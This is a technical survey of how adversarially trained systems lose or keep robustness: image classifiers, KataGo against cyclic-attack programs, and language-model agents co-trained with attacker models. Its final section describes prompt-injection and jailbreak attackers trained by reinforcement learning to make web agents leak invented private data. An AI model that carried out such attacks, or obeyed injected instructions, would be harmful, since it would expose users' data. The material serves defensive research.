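RAMP trains the network on the more damaging of each image's ℓ∞ and ℓ1 versions. If the network already classifies the ℓ∞ version correctly, a penalty pulls its output for the ℓ1 version towards its output for the ℓ∞ one. RAMP also mixes in the useful part of the weight changes that training on unaltered images would make. Its lead over MAX is 0.6 points, no more than the variation between runs.

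A more informative comparison is with an ℓ∞ specialist of the same type, which had 47.4% accuracy under ℓ∞. Union accuracy could hardly have been higher than that, even without any conflict between attacks. RAMP's union accuracy was within 3 points of this, so most of the failures seem to be due to the difficulty of the ℓ∞ attack itself.

Joint training protects reliably only against the attacks it includes. E-AT leaves out ℓ2 attacks because, at the usual budgets, training against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks already provides most of the resistance to them. When Jiang and Singh tripled the ℓ2 budget, E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for MAX.

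### Conflict or too little data

If a shortfall shrinks with more data or a larger network, it was at least partly a practical limit. Jiang and Singh used RAMP to fine-tune CIFAR-10 networks already trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Union accuracy was 43.3% for a medium-sized network trained without extra images, 52.9% for a wider network trained with them, and 53.3% for a much larger network also trained with them. The small difference between the last two figures suggests that data mattered more than size, although the first two networks differ in both.

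*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the effect of training set size. In joint training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, increasing the number of training images from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered error on both attacked and unaltered images.

Sharing all the weights across attacks may be another practical limit on robustness. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks and chooses among them for each image. On CIFAR-100, its union accuracy under the same three kinds of attack was 18.23%, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, it reached 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for MSD.

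*Generalist++* (2025) reports a single CIFAR-10 network with 53.29% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 68.07% under ℓ2 attacks. Its "union" figure of 60.68% is the mean of those two numbers. True union accuracy counts only the images classified correctly under both attacks, so it cannot exceed 53.29%. Many of the strongest public models still resist mainly one kind of attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and found that accuracy under the worst kind of attack was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than under ℓ∞ alone.

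A network that resists two attacks separately may be less robust when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh divided one perturbation budget between ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts. This lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds of attack from 65.7% to 56.0%. Because the combined attack is new, the drop is not evidence that robustness to one attack conflicts with robustness to the other, or that the network lost robustness it once had.

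### When a network disables its training attack

Developers like one-step attacks because each needs only one gradient calculation. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that training on such an attack can lower the loss in two ways. The network may become robust, so that no allowed change does much damage. Or the loss may curve so sharply around each image that the gradient no longer points towards a damaging change, so the attack produces nearly harmless images.

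They found this second outcome in a large ImageNet network. Its error rate was 26.6% under the one-step attack it had trained on, compared with 69.6% for the same type of network without adversarial training. The error rate rose to 64.8% when they moved each image a small random distance before taking the gradient step. The network had never become robust to this simple variant, so the result is not regression.

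As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues built some of the training examples on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training could not distort. The highest error rate under attacks built on networks not used in training fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. The network still failed under multi-step attacks that used its own gradients, and stronger transferred attacks later raised its error rate to at least 78%.

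### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that a network can also become robust and then suddenly lose that robustness during the same training run. They called this "catastrophic overfitting". They trained CIFAR-10 networks on the one-step attack FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and tested them with 50 steps of PGD.

| Training with FGSM | No attack | PGD |
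|---|---|---|
| Starting from the unaltered image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, with early stopping | 70.93% | 40.38% |

Early stopping ends the run when robustness suddenly drops and uses the network saved before the collapse. The rows with early stopping show that the networks had real robustness earlier in the run. Training on PGD with similar speed-ups gave 50.69% but took 69 minutes, compared with about 12 minutes for the one-step runs.

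The usual training scores can make the collapse look like progress. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped at around the 13th pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM jumped.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the training examples were too uniform. FGSM starting from an unaltered image changes almost every pixel by the full budget, up or down, so the network may learn to resist only those extreme changes. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the attack tended to find changes smaller than the full budget. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the collapse to gradient masking, as in the ImageNet network. The two explanations are compatible, but *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) still described the mechanism as poorly explained.

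That paper also lists several remedies. GradAlign keeps the gradients at an image and at its adversarial version similar, while N-FGSM uses larger perturbations. A check that takes little computation also works. After each pass through the training data, Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images, and they stopped training when accuracy suddenly fell.

Catastrophic overfitting resembles regression, but the network was never trained on PGD, and its resistance to PGD was a by-product of training on FGSM. Adding more FGSM examples built against the current weights would not restore that resistance, because those examples have become too easy for the network, so training has to use a better attack.

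### Forgetting within one run

Even with a multi-step attack, adversarial examples change during training, because the program generates new ones as the network's weights change. Wang and Ding (2025), in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, tested whether networks forget earlier examples. They divided each run into five stages, saved the adversarial examples that the network classified correctly in each stage, and tested the final network on all five sets. Accuracy on each set therefore starts at 100%, and their forgetting score is the average drop from that level. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the score was 10.03 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 24.38 on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

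The measure probably overstates forgetting. It counts examples that the network once classified correctly and now gets wrong, but doesn't offset them with examples it once got wrong and now gets right, so random fluctuation also counts as forgetting. On CIFAR-10, the final network correctly classified 88.36% of the examples from the first stage and 90.21% of those from the last, so the age of the examples made little difference. Age mattered more on TinyImageNet, where the figures were 58.98% for the first stage and 75.83% for the last.

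Wang and Ding also trained a new network on the saved examples from each stage in turn, without going back to earlier sets. Accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 set fell from 93.30% to 42.24%. This drop is much worse than in the normal run. However, the network fitted each fixed set completely before moving on, much like the linear game whose learner reverses itself every round.

Their remedy, adaptive multi-teacher self-distillation (AMS), saves a copy of the network every 20 passes through the data. Later training penalises differences between the current network's outputs h and those of the saved copies hⱼ on each new adversarial example x′:

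$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \frac{\lambda}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_j(x')\,\|\,h(x')\big).$$

Here L_adv is the usual adversarial loss, D_KL is the KL divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight wⱼ is the probability that copy j assigns to the correct class, so copies that misclassify an example have less influence.

AMS lowered the forgetting score to 4.28 on CIFAR-10 and 16.27 on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it also raised a small network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.70% to 51.63%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than a point. A larger network trained with a million generated images gained only 0.66 points under AutoAttack.

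It is unclear whether less forgetting explains the higher accuracy. Ordinary replay with up to 500,000 stored examples raised the small network's accuracy to only 47.81%, which is surprising if forgetting was the main problem. The stored examples may be too weak against the newer weights. Matching the outputs of a single earlier version gave 50.45%, so most of the gain did not require several earlier versions. AMS also reduced overfitting late in training, which could account for some of the improvement.

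### Finding the cause

When an old attack works again, a developer should check for gradient masking before looking for forgetting or conflict. This requires a multi-step attack with random starts, an attack that does not use gradients, and saved versions of the model from throughout the latest run. If accuracy under the multi-step attack suddenly collapsed while accuracy under the one-step training attack rose, the likely cause is catastrophic overfitting. Joint training with a stronger attack can fix catastrophic overfitting as well as forgetting, so a developer who tries it before checking could mistake one for the other.

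The next step is to train a comparable network on both attacks together. Let P be a specialist's accuracy under the old attack, S the accuracy after sequential training and J the accuracy after joint training. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$P-S=(J-S)+(P-J).$$

If J − S accounts for most of the loss, forgetting is the more likely cause, and replay should help. If P − J accounts for most of it, the developer should suspect conflict. The developer should also compare the joint network with a network trained only against the new attack, because a conflict may reduce robustness to the new attack instead, as may have happened in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Dai and colleagues.

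A large P − J still doesn't prove that the attacks are mutually exclusive. The developer can search harder for the worst perturbation, add data or enlarge the network, and see whether the gap shrinks. If it doesn't, they may have to settle for resisting smaller attack budgets or decide which attack matters more. Combining two specialists is risky because, as Tramèr and Boneh warn, the combination may resist neither attack.

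## Go programs: repeated rounds of attack and defence

In the classifier experiments, researchers set the order of attacks in advance, so no attacker could exploit whatever the latest training had weakened. Researchers working on the Go program KataGo trained new attackers against each repaired version and also retested the old ones. The published results cover about a year and a half of repairs to KataGo itself and a nine-round experiment that tested every attacker against every defender. In both, the repaired versions mostly continued to beat old attackers but kept losing to new ones.

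### KataGo and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches through possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move. The December 2023 network needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level. More visits make KataGo harder to attack, so an attacker's win rate means little without the number of visits.

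Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker through many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the weights. Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. Later training cannot erase such a rule because it is not stored in the network's weights.

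Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the protected program, and it discovered the cyclic attack:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones that joins up with itself.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

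KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the ring was captured. A human beginner could have saved the ring by capturing the small group inside it. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the same liberties several times as information travels round the ring, and so evaluates the ring as safe.

"Cyclic" refers here to the ring of stones, not to cycling between strategies.

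The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. KataGo played these games without the passing rule, so the rule did not cause the weakness. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

### Repairs to the public program

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions with a cyclic attack under way. He picked the positions by hand and included versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties, so that the network could learn which differences matter.

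The repair worked against the attacker it was meant for. That attacker had won all 50 games at 200 visits against the last network from before the change. Against the May 2023 network, it won none of 400 games at 1,600 visits, although it still won 5.9% at a single visit.

Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacker against repaired networks, which took the equivalent of 1,155 days on a single V100 graphics processor. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the older June 2022 network fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

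In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked two later networks. By then Wu had added more cyclic positions to KataGo's training, many found by Go players online, and the share of training games starting from such positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent. The table's last column compares the attacker's training compute with KataGo's. The attacker's total includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

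| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
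| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. The attack's win rate drops sharply when KataGo's search exceeds 1,024 visits.

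The gift attacker won no games against the June 2022 network, even at four visits. But Wu found that older networks also misjudged the positions this attacker exploits, which suggests that training on cyclic positions did not create the weakness. The attacker had probably just specialised in steering the December 2023 network into those positions. An old defender that beats a new attacker may therefore still have the weakness the attacker exploits.

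The "continuous" attacker got its name because Tseng and colleagues kept switching its opponent to the latest KataGo network during several months of training. In February 2024, Wu added positions from its games and from the gift attacker's games to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits was 3%, down from 65%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

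Tseng and colleagues responded with the "big" attacker, which builds a larger ring. They trained it for 293 GPU-days, starting from the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network. It also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the continuous attacker, which had trained against that network. The weakness that the big attacker exploited therefore existed before the February additions.

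### Nine rounds of training

KataGo's official training uses few attack positions because its main purpose is to produce a strong player. Tseng and colleagues tested whether heavier and repeated adversarial training could use up the supply of attacks. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the defender, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest in self-play. Stop when its win rate against the attacker levels off.
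2. Freeze the new defender and continue training the attacker against it, at first with few visits and then with more. Stop when the attacker wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used its compute budget.

Tseng and colleagues chose the 18% figure after preliminary tests. When less than about 80% of the training data came from self-play, the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and when 95% or more did, it learned to resist the attacker more slowly. They settled on 90%. A self-play game produces twice as much data as a game against the attacker, because the network learns from both sides' moves, so about 90% of the data comes from self-play when 82% of the games do. The final defender was still superhuman, but it lost 66% of its games against the original network when both used 4,096 visits.

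Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenders took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. Tseng and colleagues had no consistent rule for when to stop training an attacker, and they lowered the target as progress slowed. The first two attackers trained against defenders using up to 1,024 visits, but those in rounds 5, 6 and 8 reached only 32, 16 and 16 visits, so several defenders trained against weak opponents.

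### What the cross-play matrix found

Tseng and colleagues played every saved attacker against every saved defender at several levels of search. With 16 or more visits, a defender could typically beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. At 256 visits, each new defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker, but rarely 100%. All the defenders remained vulnerable when they searched very little.

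The final defender beat all eight attackers from the earlier rounds. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work from the research institute FAR.AI, each defender also resisted the original cyclic attack.

Tseng and colleagues then trained a ninth attacker, for longer than most of the others. It won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much compute as training the defender. The attacker's total includes all the earlier attackers, and the defender's includes KataGo's original training and all the preceding rounds. The ninth attacker alone took 1,005 GPU-days to train.

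Each attacker's results against the defender it was trained to beat are a misleading measure of that defender's robustness. The attackers did badly in rounds 5, 6 and 8 and well in round 9, but the ninth attacker also beat every earlier defender, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that the fifth, sixth and eighth defenders were probably no more robust than the last one, and that their attackers had got stuck on poor strategies during training.

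The ninth attacker built on training from all the previous rounds, an advantage a real attacker might not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more attackers against the final defender without access to the intermediate defenders. Both new attackers built rings. The first started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's compute. The second started from the finished original attacker and won 91% with 9% of the compute.

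These attackers used 600 visits, slightly more than the defender, but this does not explain their success, because the first attacker still won 13% of games when it used no search.

The nine rounds made the network harder to beat at high visits but not at low visits. At 4,096 visits, the first of the two new attackers won only 4% of games and the second only 5%, and both had stopped improving. The original attacker, by contrast, had quickly become effective against the unrepaired network at high visits once it found its strategy. At 256 visits, the first new attacker won over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the unrepaired network.

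Some of the resistance also carried over to an unfamiliar opponent. The first four defenders did progressively better against the continuous attacker, which none of them had trained against, and later defenders stayed at about the same level. The final defender lost only 5% of its games against this attacker.

### Why the old attacks did not return

In each round, the defender played only the newest attacker. Image classifiers trained this way lost much of their resistance to earlier attacks, but the Go defenders did not. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training window, the store of recent game data from which KataGo draws its training examples.

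The window grows as data accumulates, but more slowly than the total. It held 68 million rows when the experiment began, because the June 2022 network had already trained on 2.9 billion. The nine rounds of defence training took 256 million steps in total. At KataGo's rate of about 250,000 rows per million steps, that is roughly 64 million rows, so games from the first round were still in the window at the end of the ninth.

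The defenders were therefore training with replay, although Tseng and colleagues had not planned it. The window served much the same purpose as a hall of fame in simulated evolution, but it stored old games instead of old opponents. KataGo's official training had a similar safeguard because Wu kept adding attack positions to a collection.

The explanation is plausible but untested, because Tseng and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a shorter window. The defences may have lasted for other reasons. The attacks all involved rings, so training against a new one may have reinforced the defence against the old ones. More than four-fifths of the games were ordinary self-play, and the learning rate was a tenth of KataGo's default, which may have limited how much each round changed the network.

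The attackers had no such replay, because their training took many more steps and used a smaller window, so all the data from one round had left the window before the next round ended. They still beat the older defenders. Tseng and colleagues take this to mean that the new strategies also work well against earlier defenders.

A defender has a harder task than an attacker because it must answer every attack that still works, while an attacker does not need to keep an old strategy if its new one exploits a weakness that the old defenders share. The attackers' results therefore do not show that the defenders would have kept their resistance without the window. Attackers can lose old skills too, as the one that Wang and colleagues retrained did.

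### A failure to generalise

The original attacker used a cyclic attack to win 97% of games against KataGo before the repair, and almost none after it. A different attacker later won 47% with a variant it had learned, which the repair did not cover. This history looks like regression only if every cyclic attack counts as the same attack.

This would be regression only if an earlier version of KataGo had resisted that variant, but the June 2022 network lost 55.8% of its games to the retrained attacker. The big attacker also beat networks from before the February 2024 repair, and the ninth attacker in the experiment beat every earlier defender. These weaknesses existed before the latest training, which did not remove them. The defenders had learned to stop particular attackers but had not learned a general defence against rings.

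To a human player, the differences between the attacks are small. The second attacker placed a very large group inside the ring, while the fourth, fifth and sixth used a small one. The seventh and eighth added fights in which players can take turns recapturing single stones, and the ninth returned to a small, almost minimal group. Some features recurred, but the earlier attackers that used them still lost to the final defender. According to Tseng and colleagues, a person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

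Cyclic positions can differ in many ways, including the size of the ring, the number of liberties and the state of the surrounding groups. Ordinary self-play rarely produces these positions, so the network has few examples to learn a general rule from. An attacker only needs to find one variant that the defender misjudges.

The second of the two attackers trained separately against the final defender shows most clearly how narrow the defence was. It started from the original attacker and needed only 211 GPU-days of further training to win 91% of games at 512 visits. Its rings also looked much like the original's. Playing against a frozen old attacker is therefore a fair way to check for regression, but it is a poor test of safety because a little retraining may be enough to make that attacker win again.

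Replaying more old attacks cannot solve this problem unless the collection covers many more variants. Since defending against a fixed attack took little compute, Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, so that a defender could train against a much larger and more varied set. They also propose methods such as PSRO, which trains against a mixture of strategies, and defences that update while an attacker is still learning.

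The experiment was a single run in one game, and almost all the attackers were derived from the same original. Its nine rounds don't rule out that old attacks would work again in a longer series, or after the early games had left the training window.

### Changing the type of network

All the Go programs that Wang and colleagues had beaten probably used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Such a network might have trouble recognising a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

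The original attacker, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. As the transformer's training progressed, it became stronger at ordinary Go but more vulnerable to the original attacker. So convolution alone does not explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, but do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

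In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues got better results with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They trained it and a purely convolutional network on games between strong human players. Both then played the original attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring, with 30 games per opening. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games and the mixed network lost 23.91%. But the attacker had not trained against either network, and KataGo's repaired versions had also done well against this attacker until Wang and colleagues retrained it.

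KataGo has since adopted a transformer design. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a Go analysis service, reports significantly stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It gives no results against trained attackers, and stronger play may not protect KataGo from them, since it was already far stronger than any human when the first cyclic attack beat it.

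## Language models trained against an attacking model

The Go defenders' training data included old games by accident, but researchers who train language models against an attacking model often keep old attackers in training deliberately. They expect the defender to forget earlier attacks otherwise, though few have measured whether it does.

Most of this work concerns prompt injections and jailbreaks. A prompt injection is text planted in something a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. A jailbreak is a request worded to get harmful help that a model would normally refuse to give. Both are ordinary text, so another language model can write them. The attacking and defending models learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model's behaviour receives a score, called a reward, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to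 make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

### How attacker and defender train together

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, trained web agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by clicking and typing on web pages. Their method, ARLAS, gives the agent some invented private data, such as a password, and trains an attacker to make the agent leak it. An episode runs as follows:

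1. The attacker reads the task and the page, then writes an injection. The program inserts it at a random line of the page.
2. The agent reads the altered page and chooses an action.
3. The two repeat these steps until the agent leaks private data, finishes the task or has taken five steps.
4. The program rewards both models according to the outcome.

| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
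|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private data | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

An agent that ignored every page would be safe but would never earn a positive reward. The game is not strictly zero-sum, because both sides lose in the third outcome, although Wang and colleagues call it zero-sum. The proof that fictitious play converges in zero-sum games therefore does not directly apply.

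The program runs 16 episodes of each task and compares their rewards. An episode with reward r earns the credit

$$A=\frac{r-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If the agent succeeds in 4 of the 16 episodes, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each successful episode gets a credit of 1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58, and training makes the actions in the successful episodes more likely. If all 16 episodes have the same outcome, every credit is zero and the program discards the group. To avoid starting with too many such groups, Wang and colleagues first trained both models to imitate successful episodes by larger models.

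### ARLAS and its archive of attackers

The usual procedure pairs the newest agent with the newest attacker. Wang and colleagues argue that this can lead to cycling, in which the agent learns to resist attack pattern A but forgets how to resist pattern B, and has to relearn that defence when the attacker returns to B.

To keep the agent from becoming vulnerable to earlier attacks again, ARLAS follows the hall of fame from simulated evolution. It saves every version of the attacker and, for each of the agent's training episodes, picks one at random with equal probability. In the tenth iteration, the newest attacker therefore appears in only about a tenth of the agent's episodes. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, so it has to look for new weaknesses because attacks that work only on outdated agents earn no reward. It may forget its old attacks, but the agent still trains against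 them through the saved versions.

Wang and colleagues saved the attacker and the agent at five stages: before training, after imitation, and after 5, 10 and 15 iterations of reinforcement learning. They tested every agent against every attacker on new web tasks to produce a cross-play matrix. For agents built on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, each attacker's success rate fell as the agent's training progressed, with no sign of regression between these stages. But when the attacker and agent came from the same stage, the attacker's success rate rose with each stage. As in Go, the defender kept its old defences, but new attacks succeeded more often.

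However, a fixed attacker's success rate did not fall steadily against Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer. Wang and colleagues say this is because attacks on the model rarely succeeded even at the start, which left little room for improvement. At such low rates, a small rise could be regression or chance.

Wang and colleagues made their stage-by-stage matrices only for the full method. A matrix for an agent trained without the archive of old attackers would have tested the argument about patterns A and B, because that agent is the one expected to forget. They trained such agents but compared only the final versions. On the web tasks, the full method's agent was the safest against every method's final attacker, and the agent trained without the archive improved less. This supports keeping old attackers, but it does not show that forgetting caused the difference.

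Another comparison used AgentDojo, a public set of tasks and prompt injections that the agents had not trained on.

| Gemma 3 12B agent | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| ARLAS without the archive | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| SPAG | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| Trained on tasks only, with no attacker | 8.0% | 21.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training against a population of attackers is critical, but their results for SPAG make this doubtful. SPAG is an older method for training language models in adversarial word games, and Wang and colleagues adapted it to web tasks. It matched ARLAS even though it has no archive and pairs the newest models with each other. The other main difference from ARLAS is that SPAG learns from episodes collected beforehand instead of fresh ones, so a change in the learning rule apparently helped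 as much as the archive did.

AgentDojo measures how well a defence carries over to unfamiliar attacks. None of the agents had learned to resist these injections, so the results can't show whether further training makes an agent lose resistance it once had.

### CoER and memory on both sides

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives both the attacker and the agent a memory. The agent works in seven simulated settings, including banking, shopping and travel. The attacker can plant several injections during one task, and it sees the agent's reaction to each before writing the next. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without completing it, and −1 if the attack succeeds.

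The attacker and defender both start from Qwen3.5-9B. In 40% of the attacked training episodes, the current versions face each other. In 25%, the current defender faces a saved earlier attacker, and in another 25%, the current attacker faces a saved earlier defender. The remaining 10% use fixed attack templates. The saved attackers are meant to keep the defender using its old defences, while the saved defenders give the attacker more varied behaviour to learn from.

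CoER's memory is much smaller than ARLAS's. It holds up to four saved versions of each side, and the program favours those with high recent scores. An attacker that every recent defender beats scores badly and may be dropped, although it is the opponent needed to reveal when a later defender has become vulnerable to it again. The Nash memory described earlier keeps such strategies in reserve for this reason.

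Zhang and colleagues trained four versions to measure the effect of memory, and tested each version's defender on 1,187 attacked tasks. The last column shows how often each version's attacker beat the untrained model, counting only episodes where the attacker had a chance to inject anything.

| Saved opponents | Tasks completed safely | Attack success rate | Attacker's success against the untrained model |
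|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.73% | 28.48% | 57.40% |
| For the defender only | 52.15% | 27.97% | 58.20% |
| For the attacker only | 52.65% | 27.55% | 63.10% |
| For both | 54.09% | 26.37% | 65.65% |

Training the defender against old attackers, as ARLAS does, added only 5 safely completed tasks out of 1,187. Training the attacker against old defenders added 11, and doing both added 28. If forgetting had been the main problem, old attackers would probably have helped the defender most. The attacker changed more, becoming more effective when it had trained against a range of defenders.

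Each version comes from a single training run, and Zhang and colleagues call the differences descriptive. When they tested the version without memory three times, its rate of safe completion had a standard deviation of 1.05 points, more than twice the 0.42-point gain from old attackers. The gain from memory on both sides was better supported, at 1.9 points over three tests, but a second training run might still have given a different result. The versions also differed in how often each model trained on current opponents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

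### Learning from demonstrations

Co-training can leave weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Zhang and colleagues cite ARLAS and GPT-Red (an attacker trained against several defenders) as examples. They therefore added a supervised stage, in which the defender imitates examples of good behaviour. They ran the saved attackers against two stronger models and kept only the episodes in which the stronger model resisted the attack and finished the task. The defender then trained on 5,760 demonstrations, about 15% of which contained no attack.

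This stage cut the attack success rate from 25.78% to 0.22% and raised safe completion from 54.84% to 76.24%, averaged over three tests of one trained model. Memory on both sides raised safe completion by about 2 points, compared with about 21 for this stage.

Co-training still contributed to this result. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations fixed and varied the model that received them and the attacks used to collect them.

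| Attack success rate | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under co-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from the untrained model | 15.00% | 5.98% |
| Starting from the co-trained defender | 9.01% | 0.25% |

Even the weakest combination, which used no co-training, did better than co-training without demonstrations (26.37%). Some of this improvement probably comes from copying more capable models. Attacks on GLM-5.2, one of the two teachers, succeeded only 0.42% of the time in the same test.

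Zhang and colleagues also checked whether saved attackers could still beat the finished defender. Four of them each made two attempts at every task. The first attempt succeeded on 0.25% of tasks, and at least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 4.97%, compared with 23.00% for the model trained on fixed-attack demonstrations alone. The eight-attempt measure is the counterpart of union accuracy, since a task counts as safe only if every attempt fails.

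The finished defender resisted most attacks from its saved attackers. Those attackers had also helped produce its demonstrations, so the test is a fair check of whether the defender had learned that material. The test does not show what memory contributed, because the four versions with different memories all faced the same test attacker rather than a series of old ones.

Zhang and colleagues froze the finished defender and continued training one of its attackers, whose success rate never exceeded 0.59%. On AgentLAB, a separate benchmark, attacks written by GPT-5.4 succeeded 14.12% of the time, down from 15.81% before the supervised stage. The demonstrations that nearly eliminated the familiar attacks therefore hardly helped against these new ones.

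### A guarantee at equilibrium

If training reached an equilibrium, a defender would not need an archive. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a game about jailbreaks. The attacker writes a prompt y_A and the defender answers with y_D. A reward model, which is a network trained to judge answers, gives the pair a score r between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. If the two reach a Nash equilibrium, with the defender following strategy π*_D, then for every possible prompt

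$$r\big(y_A,\,\pi_D^{*}(y_A)\big)\ge 0 ,$$

which means that the answer is safe.

Liu and colleagues assume that a plain refusal scores zero because it is safe but useless. The defender can always refuse, so its score at equilibrium cannot be below zero. No individual prompt can lead to a negative score either, because the attacker could then gain by switching to that prompt, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

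A defender at this equilibrium could not regress, because the guarantee covers all attacks, including old ones. But the theorem assumes that play converges, which learning in small steps does not guarantee even in simple zero-sum games. Until play converges, the theorem's guarantee does not cover any attack. "Safe" is also defined by the reward model's score, and if the defender's answers are partly random, only their average score has to be at least zero.

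Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses a modified version of the game in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The proof requires an attacker that can switch to any prompt that works, but the attacker in Self-RedTeam rewrites a given request. The rewards also include terms for using the right format and staying close to the original request. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect equilibrium may be hard to achieve and treat the theorem as a motivation for the design.

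Self-RedTeam trains on each batch of attacks as soon as the current model writes it, so an old attack stays in training only while the current attacker still produces it. Liu and colleagues report that this worked better on jailbreak benchmarks than training a defender on fixed attacks, but benchmark scores like these cannot show whether a model has become vulnerable to earlier attacks again.

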